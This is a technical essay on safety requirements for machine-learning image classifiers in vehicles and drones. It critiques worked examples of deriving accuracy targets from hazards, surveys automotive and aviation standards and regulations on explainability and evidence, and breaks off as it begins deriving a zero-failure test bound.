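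The limit on false reports still permits 360 of them an hour at ten frames a second, so the decision software has to filter them out. The wording of the limit is also ambiguous. In Hawkins' version, the detector shall not detect an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99% of frames must be free of false reports, which matches the AMLAS paper. It could also mean only that a false report may not have a confidence score above 99%. A detector that reports an absent sign in every frame with a score of 98% would fail under the first reading but pass under the second.

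Stage 2 then translates all three requirements into a single score, mean average precision. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other as the confidence threshold changes, and the mean covers all labels if there are several. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently, as measured by intersection over union:

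$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}.$$

The resulting requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This requirement is testable, but a detector can meet it and still break the first requirement, which allows misses in only 5% of frames. For example, a detector might find 90% of the signs in the test frames with no false reports and miss the other 10% at every threshold. Its precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond it, so the area under the precision-recall curve is exactly 0.90. The detector passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

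A good score doesn't guarantee that the position requirement is met either. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 9.4 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the software infers distance from the size of the box, a box one pixel too small in each direction puts the sign almost 90 metres away. That error is eight times the permitted 1.2 metres, but the IoU is 0.80, above the 0.5 that many tests accept. With this camera, a one-pixel error stays within the limit only when the sign is closer than about 30 metres.

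Both York publications propose to justify the 0.90 by calculating distances from the images and showing that boxes that violate the score requirement also violate the position requirement. The justification needs the converse, because the test will pass some unsafe detectors unless every detector that misplaces signs too badly fails the score requirement. The figures are illustrative, and the simulation that Paterson and colleagues suggest as another way to validate requirements might reveal the problem. Separate limits on recall, false reports and position error, each at stated distances, would avoid it.

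### From failures per hour to accuracy per frame

A second York example attempts the whole chain with probabilities. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a driver assistant that uses a camera and a learned lane-marking detector to keep a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. They first give a conventional requirement, that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected lane positions. It is hard to see how a detector could fail a test of this requirement, since whatever it outputs is a detected position, and "visible" has no threshold.

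They replace it with a series of linked numerical limits. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be less than $10^{-8}$ per hour. For the perception system, this means that the estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. The software may extrapolate from old lane markings for at most 0.94 seconds. Unlike the stop-sign requirements, these limit how long an error may last. The Tempe crash and the example of ten misses in a row showed that such a limit is essential.

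The final step turns the limit into accuracy per frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of errors throughout 143 frames to stay below $6 \times 10^{-10}$. The answer depends almost entirely on how one error affects the next:

| Assumption about successive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame | Lowest permitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 86% | 14% |
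| Error probability grows 5% per frame and stops at 1 | 24% | 76% |
| Error probability grows 5% per frame without limit | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| One error always lasts for all 143 frames | 0.00000006% | 99.99999994% |

The published calculation gives the 97.3% by multiplying 143 growing probabilities, but these exceed 1 after about 74 frames, which is impossible. Capping them at 1 would permit nine times as many errors. The $6 \times 10^{-10}$ limit also needs a unit. At the 100 frames a second that the paper's figures imply, an hour contains about 2,500 stretches of 143 frames. If the limit applies to each stretch, the hourly total is about 300 times what the perception requirement allows.

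Shahbeigi and colleagues then adopt an accuracy of 88.9% instead of 97.3%, which permits four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the architecture and validation results but don't show the calculation. A test can easily show that a detector falls short of 88.9%, but a pass is weak evidence that its failure rate is as low as $10^{-8}$ per hour. Counting how often errors last for 143 frames would address the hazard more directly. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures always occur when a particular input appears, and that developers must remove these rather than assign them a probability.

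Its position requirement has a simpler defect. The average mean squared error must be less than "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres. An average of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the original limit. An average can also be low despite a few very large errors.

Readers can see these weaknesses because Shahbeigi and colleagues published the steps. *The missing link* had criticised an earlier safety-case pattern for giving no details of how engineers should refine system requirements into requirements on the model. Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

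### Human vision as the standard

When the hazard does not imply a threshold, developers often compare the classifier with a person. Hawkins requires the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To test this, he adds artificial haze to the images and finds that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. Comparing the model with a driver would also require knowing how well people do at that strength and how many metres of visibility it represents.

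*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) proposes defining robustness by the image changes that people tolerate. To set a limit on blur, for instance, developers could show people increasingly blurred images and record the blur level at which people's labels start to become less accurate. Up to that level, blurring must not make the classifier's labels less accurate. Developers could also require that the classifier's labels stay the same, which they can check without knowing the correct labels.

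This requirement partly avoids the specification problem, because people can recognise a pedestrian without being able to define one. Tests can also show whether a classifier fails it, and the threshold comes from data. But the requirement only limits how much performance changes, so a classifier that finds only half of all pedestrians in clear images can pass if it still finds half in blurred ones. Developers therefore need a separate limit on misses.

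At night the human standard can be too lenient. Suppose people can recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road only from 25 metres away. A car at 80 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop at the braking rate used in the earlier examples. A classifier that matches human vision would meet the human standard, but the car would still hit the pedestrian. To meet a requirement derived from stopping distance, the developers would have to add a sensor that works in the dark or reduce the car's speed.

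Radar has almost no human standard to measure, because people have no everyday skill in recognising pedestrians from echoes. Labellers can use a camera image taken at the same moment, but the radar labels then omit anyone the camera could not show, and radar matters most for detecting those people. A physical standard makes more sense, such as a required detection rate at a given signal-to-noise ratio.

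Seen from directly above, a person is little more than a head and shoulders. A trained image analyst would probably recognise more from this angle than a member of the public, so a standard based on human performance depends on who takes part in the experiment. The hazard gives a firmer standard, which is that the drone must recognise a child on the ground while it still has enough height and battery to choose another landing site.

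### Requirements on the data and the operating domain

Since the images act as part of the specification, they need requirements of their own. AMLAS groups these under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The stop-sign example has five:

| Data requirement | What would fail it |
|---|---|
| Images sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | Nothing, until "sufficiently" has a measure; the developers accepted a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
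| Only signs found on UK roads | Any foreign sign; the developers had to remove some from the German images |
| Every box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | A box that cuts off a corner, but not one that fills the entire image |
| Equal numbers of images for every UK sign | A simple count; rare wildlife signs fell short, so the developers merged them under one label |
| Images for every viable combination of conditions | An empty combination, once someone has defined "viable" and "medium rain" |

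The last requirement is much more demanding than it looks. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign there are 74,304, so the 52,000 images could not include one of each. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, so the developers can exclude some, such as those that rarely occur in nature, but they have to justify each exclusion. They found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, which raises the question of whether synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

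Training on equal numbers of images of each sign helps a model learn the rare ones, while verification images should include a higher proportion of difficult cases than occurs on the road. A score on either set therefore does not estimate the failure rate on the road unless the images are reweighted by how often each condition occurs there.

Label accuracy limits what any test can establish. If 2% of the verification labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 98%, while one that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score 100%. Testing a 1% limit on false reports requires a label error rate well below 1%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that labelling errors can also be concentrated in certain groups. An average over all labels is therefore not enough. In SMIRK's simulator, the software places every pedestrian, so their positions are known.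 This largely removes the labelling problem, but it remains unclear how closely simulated pedestrians resemble real ones.

All these requirements hold only within an operating domain. Shahbeigi and colleagues build their domain from "partial operational domains", such as a highway in sunshine, and attach accuracy requirements to each. They then vary one attribute at a time and merge the results until the parts cover the whole domain. Developers may leave out an attribute such as air temperature if it does not affect the detector, but they must record the omission. They must also merge with care, because tests in daytime rain and on dry nights do not cover rain at night.

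The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes the operating conditions for the whole system from a more detailed set for the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the component's set must include each parameter's distribution as well as its range. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its example concerns collision avoidance rather than images, but the distribution also matters for a drone's camera. A set of 9,990 images taken at 60 metres and ten taken at 5 metres technically covers an altitude range of 5 to 60 metres, but it would be useless for recognising a child during the last part of a descent.

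The vehicle must also be able to detect these conditions while it is moving. If the detector is safe only up to "medium" fog, something on board must measure the fog to determine when the car has left its operating domain. Hawkins allows the image-preparation software to reject images that are too dark or too noisy and to trigger a safe state. A test can check this by feeding the software such images and counting how many it lets through.

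## What standards and regulators require

The main standards and approval rules for cars and aircraft set no minimum accuracy for an image classifier. Some require the developer to derive a minimum from the hazards and justify it, as in the stop-sign example. Others require tests of the whole vehicle and leave the classifier to the manufacturer. They also differ in legal force. A carmaker needs type approval to sell a new model in the European Union, whereas ISO standards are voluntary, although a court may ask after a crash why the carmaker ignored one. Several of these documents mention explanations, usually as support for other evidence.

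### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for instance when a memory error corrupts a network's weights. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, the share of driving in which it could occur, and how easily the driver or someone else could prevent harm. Based on these ratings, they assign the hazard one of four integrity levels, from A to D (the strictest), or none. For software, the standard relies on written requirements, reviews and tests that run the code.

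Code coverage tests reveal little about a classifier, because a neural network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image. One photograph of an empty road can run nearly every line. The information that distinguishes a pedestrian from a post is in the weights, which no programmer wrote. ISO 26262 has no clauses specific to learned models or to explaining their outputs.

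ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions by design. A classifier can also miss a dark coat at dusk while working as built. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting the operating domain. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

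The guidance on machine learning in ISO 21448 suggests that interpretability analysis, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, can serve as a pass/fail criterion. For example, a developer might decide that a pedestrian classifier fails if more than 1% of its attribution maps put most of the weight outside the person. The developer would have to justify the 1% threshold and show that the maps accurately reflect how the model reaches its outputs, because inaccurate maps could cause a sound classifier to fail or an unsound one to pass. The criterion is also only a weak indicator of the hazard, since the pavement under someone's feet can be legitimate evidence that the shape is a person.

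The same analysis is less risky when engineers use it to search for unknown scenarios. If the maps suggest that a classifier relies on crosswalk stripes, engineers can photograph people away from crosswalks and count how many the classifier misses. The classifier then passes or fails based on that count, so a misleading map only leads engineers to take some unnecessary photographs.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard but must later convert to one or withdraw. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify their data, analyse the causes of errors, plan how to monitor the component in service, and combine the results into an assurance argument. Hawkins's BSI example applies the specification to the stop-sign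 detector.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property, alongside others such as robustness. Its link to safety is indirect, because a classifier that misses a pedestrian causes the same collision whether or not anyone can explain the miss. A requirement that "the model shall be explainable" cannot be tested, because it specifies nothing to measure. Explanations can reduce risk if somebody uses them to find and correct errors, so a checkable requirement has to name the user and the task. For example, it could require that engineers be able to determine, for any reported miss, whether the classifier or the tracker failed to register the pedestrian.

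UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and lists many topics the case must address, including machine learning and its training data. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance or prescribe an explanation method. A developer may use attribution maps as evidence, but the assessor can ask for reasons to trust them.

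None of these four documents is a manual for explanation methods. The closest thing to one is ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a general technical specification that sets out objectives and approaches for explainability across an AI system's life and distinguishes what users, developers, evaluators and auditors need. It is voluntary and applies to every kind of AI, so a carmaker cannot use it to determine which evidence is sufficient for a pedestrian classifier.

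### Approval rules for road vehicles

European countries, Japan and many others approve vehicles under regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers level 3 lane keeping on motorways in the countries that apply it. Most of its requirements concern the car's behaviour. For example, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. The original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, also required the sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead. Braking from 60 km/h at 7 metres per second squared takes about 20 metres, which leaves the perception system 26 metres of travel, or about fifteen frames at ten per second, to recognise the pedestrian.

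Regulation 157 also gives approval authorities access to the manufacturer's safety analysis and requires the car to record events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. Those records don't have to include images or the classifier's labels. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators could use them to establish whether the system was driving, but not that it had labelled a woman as a vehicle. Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers level 2 assistance and concentrates on keeping the driver attentive.

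WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, scheduled a June 2026 vote on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and reports on vehicles in service. A new UN regulation enters into force at least six months after governments are notified of it, so manufacturers cannot obtain approvals under this one before early 2027. In the safety case, manufacturers would have to argue that the classifier is good enough, and they could use explanations to support that argument.

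The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for approving driverless vehicles. Its original version covers vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, travel between hubs, and automated parking. It limits approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 a year of each type. The manufacturer has to document its hazard analysis, open its safety management to audit, demonstrate the vehicle in a set of traffic scenarios and report safety problems after approval. If it relies on simulation, it also has to show that the simulation is credible. The regulation doesn't set a minimum score for a classifier or require an explanation of its labels.

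In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines the required level of safety by reference to careful and competent human drivers. The Act is binding, but the government planned to have the full authorisation scheme running in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. As the examples of fog and unlit roads showed, human performance has to be measured before this standard can be turned into a limit on missed pedestrians.

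The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can test them, investigate defects and seek recalls such as Waymo's over construction zones and flooded roads. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated systems. The federal rule closest to a requirement on a classifier is Standard 127 of 2024, which requires automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles, including for pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and had an original deadline of September 2029. A car passes the pedestrian test if it brakes for a dummy on a test track, regardless of how its software labels the dummy. California also requires permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles.

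China's industry ministry must approve each car model before it can be sold. In December 2025 it approved the first two level 3 models, for use on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Three months earlier it had published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 assistance, which includes track and road tests and is planned to take effect in January 2027. Like the other approval rules, these measures assess the vehicle's behaviour and the maker's processes. One advantage is that the tests also work for a network that turns images straight into a trajectory, without producing a label to inspect.

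### EASA's nine objectives for explainability

Aviation guidance covers the network's internal workings in more depth. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, has the most detailed treatment of explanations. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that select and carry out actions while a person oversees and can override them (Level 2). A drone that chooses its own landing site with nobody able to intervene would be Level 3, which EASA left for later.

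The concept paper is not binding by itself, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance. Its central requirement is "learning assurance", a planned set of actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. These actions must also show that the model performs, generalises and withstands disturbances as required. The paper adds explainability to learning assurance. EASA calls explainability impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance, but concedes that learning assurance may not make a complex neural network transparent enough.

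The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Nine objectives apply this definition to developers, certification authorities and investigators. The last column below shows how they might apply to a camera system like TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along a taxiway under a pilot's oversight.

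| Objective | What the applicant should do | Taxiway example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Network developers, certification staff, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Define what each group needs from the explanations | Evidence on whether the estimate depends on the painted centre line |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet those needs | Attribution maps for selected images |
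| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate its confidence in the output | An estimated error in metres with each position |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operating domain, in range and distribution | Checks on light, glare and camera angle |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | An alarm when the position jumps by 5 metres between frames |
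| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified limits | A handover to the pilot when the estimated error is too large |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of these three monitors in the recorded data | A time-stamped log of alarms |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide means to retrieve it | Images, estimates, steering commands and the pilot's actions |

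Only the first three objectives concern explanations in the usual sense of what in the input or the model produced an output. The others concern confidence, monitoring and records, so an applicant could do substantial work under the heading of explainability without producing any attribution maps.

### The three goals

Under EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to support at least three goals. One is "strengthening the input-output link", which means getting better evidence that the output depends on the right parts of the input. For the taxiway system, developers could use an explanation map to check whether the position estimate depends on the centre line or on a row of lamps beside it. They could then paint out the line in test images and see whether the estimate changes.

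Checks for residual bias apply to both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers might look for differences like the one between bright and dark TaxiNet images. A separate count for each lighting condition was enough to find that network's weakness in the dark, without an explanation. An explanation could add more where developers have not thought to record the relevant condition, because it might draw their attention to an unexpected feature that they can then count.

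It is much harder to show that a network has no unintended behaviours. A faithful explanation of one output can reveal that the network follows oil stains, but even many acceptable explanations do not rule out a harmful response to the next image. Explanations of the whole model can in principle cover more of its behaviour, and EASA distinguishes them from explanations of single outputs. For whole-model explanations of image networks, it lists visualised filters, generated images and the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network. For single outputs, it lists simpler local approximations, visualised activations and saliency maps.

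EASA calls this list illustrative and expects research to change it. EXP-03 sets no minimum fidelity for any method. The definition does require "reliable" information, so a certification authority has grounds to ask for validation. However, the applicant has to propose what would count as validation.

EASA (2026), a policy summary for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, offers a possible principle for explanation software. An approved organisation that relies on an AI-based tool in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk, though this may be unnecessary if somebody independently verifies every output. Under this principle, software that produces explanation maps might need qualification if the maps are used to decide whether a classifier passes, but not if they only suggest new tests. EASA does not draw that comparison.

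### Confidence, monitoring and records

EXP-04 requires a confidence indication based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. A softmax score does not automatically qualify, so the developer would have to measure how often labels with a given score are correct in relevant images, or use another estimate of uncertainty.

EXP-05, the objective on inputs, is demanding because it covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. A monitor can check a single image against a range, but only a record of many images would show that a drone tested mostly on images from 60 metres now flies mostly at 5 metres. A complete monitor therefore needs a fast check on each frame and a slower one over many frames or flights.

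For EXP-09, EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The operator monitors whether flights are safe, the applicant looks for drift from the conditions assumed in the design, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. For accident investigations, the data should be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify unexpected behaviour. If the system is airborne, the record has to be in crashworthy memory that keeps data without power, and investigators need tools to convert it into a readable form.

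An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes up about 6.2 megabytes, so recording ten frames a second produces about 224 gigabytes an hour. Lossy compression reduces the volume but alters pixel values, so a network run on the recording may give a different output from the one it gave in flight. Engineers can keep short stretches at full quality around alarms and the rest at lower quality, but if an alarm fails to trigger, the footage they later need may be available only at lower quality.

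If investigators have a record of the original image and the exact version of the network, they can run the network again and apply explanation methods that the aircraft never ran. For Amazon's collision with the cart in Oregon, they could use a recorded sequence of inputs, labels and planned paths to determine whether the software missed the cart or gave priority to the other drone, without any heatmap.

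EASA sets separate objectives, under human factors, for explanations to end users such as pilots. It proposes to assess these explanations by understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. A detailed heatmap might help an engineer but arrive too late for a pilot who has two seconds to take over. EASA treats explanations as only one influence on trust, and notes that a warning of a malfunction will not increase it. A system without an end user has nobody to receive these explanations, but EASA expects the objectives for explanations to developers and investigators to remain necessary at all three levels.

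### When the evidence has to be renewed

A developer who reuses an approved model cannot always reuse its explanations. If the model is moved to another airport, EASA expects the people who need explanations, and their needs, to stay the same, but EXP-03 and all the objectives on monitoring and recording apply again. If a network that detects aircraft is reused to detect drones, all nine objectives apply. If a model is trained from the weights of an earlier one, the applicant can take credit for the earlier model's explanation methods, as long as they add what the newly trained version needs.

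EASA expects no new work on EXP-03 when a network moves to another onboard computer. This is reasonable if the network's outputs stay the same. But if engineers round the weights to fit the new computer, an explanation that was true of the old version may not be true of the new one, so it would be sensible to compare the two versions on the same images.

EASA sets a stricter limit on what applicants can propose based on how serious a failure would be. Aviation assigns parts development assurance levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no safety effect. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only if the machine-learning part contains no item at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no labelled answers, it will initially accept only level D. In conventional systems, redundancy can sometimes justify giving an item a lower level, but applicants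 may not do this for items inside the machine-learning part. EASA will therefore not initially accept a camera-based neural network whose error alone could fly an aircraft into the ground, however good its explanations are.

### How the guidance becomes a requirement

EASA can make guidance binding for a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that the existing certification rules do not adequately cover. It issued one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022, after applicants had proposed to build neural networks into their systems. EASA's stated reason was that CS-23, the certification specifications for small aeroplanes, lacks adequate provisions on explainability and ethics. The applicant must show that it meets every applicable objective in Issue 01 of the concept paper, the 2021 version that covered only Level 1.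 EASA's AI roadmap of May 2023 confirms that the concept papers were already being applied to certification projects in this way.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority posted the same special condition for consultation, with a cover page that refers readers to UK law instead of the European texts. The consultation does not impose the condition on British applicants. If the authority adopts it, applicants will have to demonstrate explainability, among other things, but the condition itself includes no test of whether an explanation is true.

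The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will lead to more general rules. In many products, AI that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk and must meet the Act's requirements directly. For cars and aircraft, the Act instead works through existing vehicle and aviation laws, which it amends. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components under those laws, it must take into account the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act.

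Those requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The transparency article requires that the people who deploy a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. For a classifier in a car, this could mean clear information about the light and weather conditions in which it works, rather than an attribution map. The Act's separate right to an explanation of certain decisions about individuals concerns other uses, such as credit and employment.

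Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and Articles 107 and 109 amend the rules on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. The Act will therefore affect carmakers mainly through future changes to type-approval rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For cars and aircraft, these dates matter less than the dates of the sector rules that will contain the requirements.

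For aviation, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It contains draft specifications on AI trustworthiness, intended as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second notice must apply the general specifications to individual domains such as aircraft design. Bailey (2025) gave 2026 as the planned year in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, but Ryan still described the notice as a future step in September. The proposals do not bind applicants until the EU adopts them.

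In parallel, EASA is extending its guidance through Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026 with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also explores Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. The Level 3 material is the most relevant to autonomous drones. The new issue is only proposed guidance, so it is two steps away from a binding rule.

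### An industry standard that is still a draft

Regulators often accept compliance with an industry standard as a way to meet their rules. For conventional aircraft software, manufacturers use DO-178C, under which they trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway". The European standards body EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to address this problem. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

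SAE International and EUROCAE have not published their joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. The joint committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases would follow by mid-2027. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two organisations to the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

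The presentation describes the seventh draft of the standard, so details may change. The draft covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after deployment. Like EASA's guidance, it goes no higher than level C. Developers still start with a conventional hazard assessment and use it to derive requirements on performance, data and process. They then apply the new standard to a bounded "machine learning constituent". AMLAS derives requirements from hazards in a similar way.

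The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That holds only if the thresholds reflect the hazard. For example, a threshold on TaxiNet's accuracy pooled across conditions would have hidden how poorly it performed in the dark. The draft places the requirements at system level, which lets developers set a separate threshold for each condition.

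The first issue of ED-324 does not cover human factors, and EASA treats explanations for pilots as a human factors topic. A separate report on human factors is also in draft. Applicants will therefore probably need more than ED-324 to satisfy EASA's explainability objectives, at least at first.

### Drones that need approval, and drones that do not

Many drones fly in the "open" category of EU Regulation 2019/947, where EASA doesn't certify image classifiers. This category covers low-risk flights, generally within the remote pilot's sight, below 120 metres and with a drone under 25 kilograms. These flights need no individual authorisation, but the drone has to meet product rules. The category doesn't allow fully autonomous flight, in which a pilot cannot intervene.

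Riskier flights, such as most deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, fall into the "specific" category. The operator assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, which determines the flight's place on a six-step scale. EASA verifies the design at the fourth step, and the drone needs a type certificate at the fifth and sixth. The "certified" category, for uses such as carrying passengers, always requires certification. EASA's machine-learning objectives therefore matter most in the certified category and at steps four to six of the specific category. A parcel drone assessed at a lower step can use a learned landing classifier based on the operator's assessment and the national authority's authorisation.

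In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules allows commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, normally within sight, without an airworthiness certificate. Delivery companies that fly farther need further permissions. Some have obtained a type certificate for the drone, and others an exemption from needing one. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for a new Part 108, on flights beyond sight, would replace type certificates with a manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets accepted industry standards. The content of those standards would then matter more, because the FAA would not necessarily examine the network itself.

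The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a rule. It favours small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and separates models fixed before deployment from models that keep learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, held in the US transport department's repository, finds that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

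Public sources do not identify a vision network that either regulator has certified for a safety-critical flight function. In the undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals within a year, for runway overrun alerts and then traffic detection. Runway alerts may not involve vision, since they can work from speed and position alone, but traffic detection would if it uses cameras. In September 2026, EASA still described AI that assists aircrew and AI in drone operations as being explored, and its list of recent work included no certified product. Relevant uses in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* include detecting obstacles on a delivery pad.

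### Ground robots and military systems

Ground robots that stay off public roads fall mainly under machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. For driverless trucks in warehouses, the international standard ISO 3691-4 requires reliable detection of people in the vehicle's path. Manufacturers often meet this requirement with a certified laser scanner that stops the truck for any obstacle, so the safety argument doesn't have to depend on the image classifier's labels.

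The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, is an internal policy that binds the armed forces. It requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and interfaces that trained operators can understand. It does not set a minimum accuracy for target classifiers or a test for the fidelity of explanations.

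### The evidence that each instrument demands

| Instrument | Status | Evidence relevant to a learned classifier | Explanations and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Hazard ratings, hardware fault analysis, software tests | No clauses on explaining learned models |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Search for hazardous scenarios; argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Suggests interpretability analysis as a pass/fail criterion |
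| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | AI safety requirements, data justification, test results, assurance argument | Explainability is a safety-related property |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case with independent assessment | No prescribed method |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where applied | Tests of vehicle behaviour, audit, event records | No explanation of labels |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Cannot apply before 2027 | In the draft, a safety case, audit, tests and in-service reports | Could support the safety case |
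| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Hazard analysis, scenario tests, credible simulation, reporting | No explanation of labels |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Binding; full scheme planned for 2027 | Safety comparable with careful, competent drivers | Depends on detailed rules |
| US federal vehicle rules | Binding | Self-certification, crash reports; pedestrian braking tests under Standard 127 | No explanation of labels |
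| Chinese market access | Binding; level 2 standard published as a draft in 2025 | Ministry admission; in the draft, track and road tests | Assessment centres on behaviour and processes |
| EASA Issue 02 | Guidance | Learning assurance, with limits on criticality | EXP-01 to EXP-09, including confidence monitoring and records |
| EASA special condition of 2022 | Binding for projects to which EASA applies it | Compliance with each applicable objective of Issue 01 | Includes that issue's explainability objectives |
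| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Extends the framework to advanced automation | Extends the existing framework |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal awaiting responses to comments | AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Intended to reflect the AI Act's requirements |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | Hazard assessment, data and performance requirements, up to level C | Human factors outside the first issue |
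| EU AI Act, for cars and aircraft | Binding through sector rules | Risk management, data governance, records, accuracy, robustness | Users must be able to interpret outputs |

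## What testing can show about reliability

Suppose engineers determine from the hazards that a car's classifier may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The simplest evidence that it meets this limit is a long test without a failure. A short calculation gives the required length.

### The zero-failure bound

Count each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial, and call it a failure if the classifier misses the person for long enough to matter. If it fails with probability $p$ in each encounter and the encounters are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The testers want $n$ to be so large that a classifier exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing by luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

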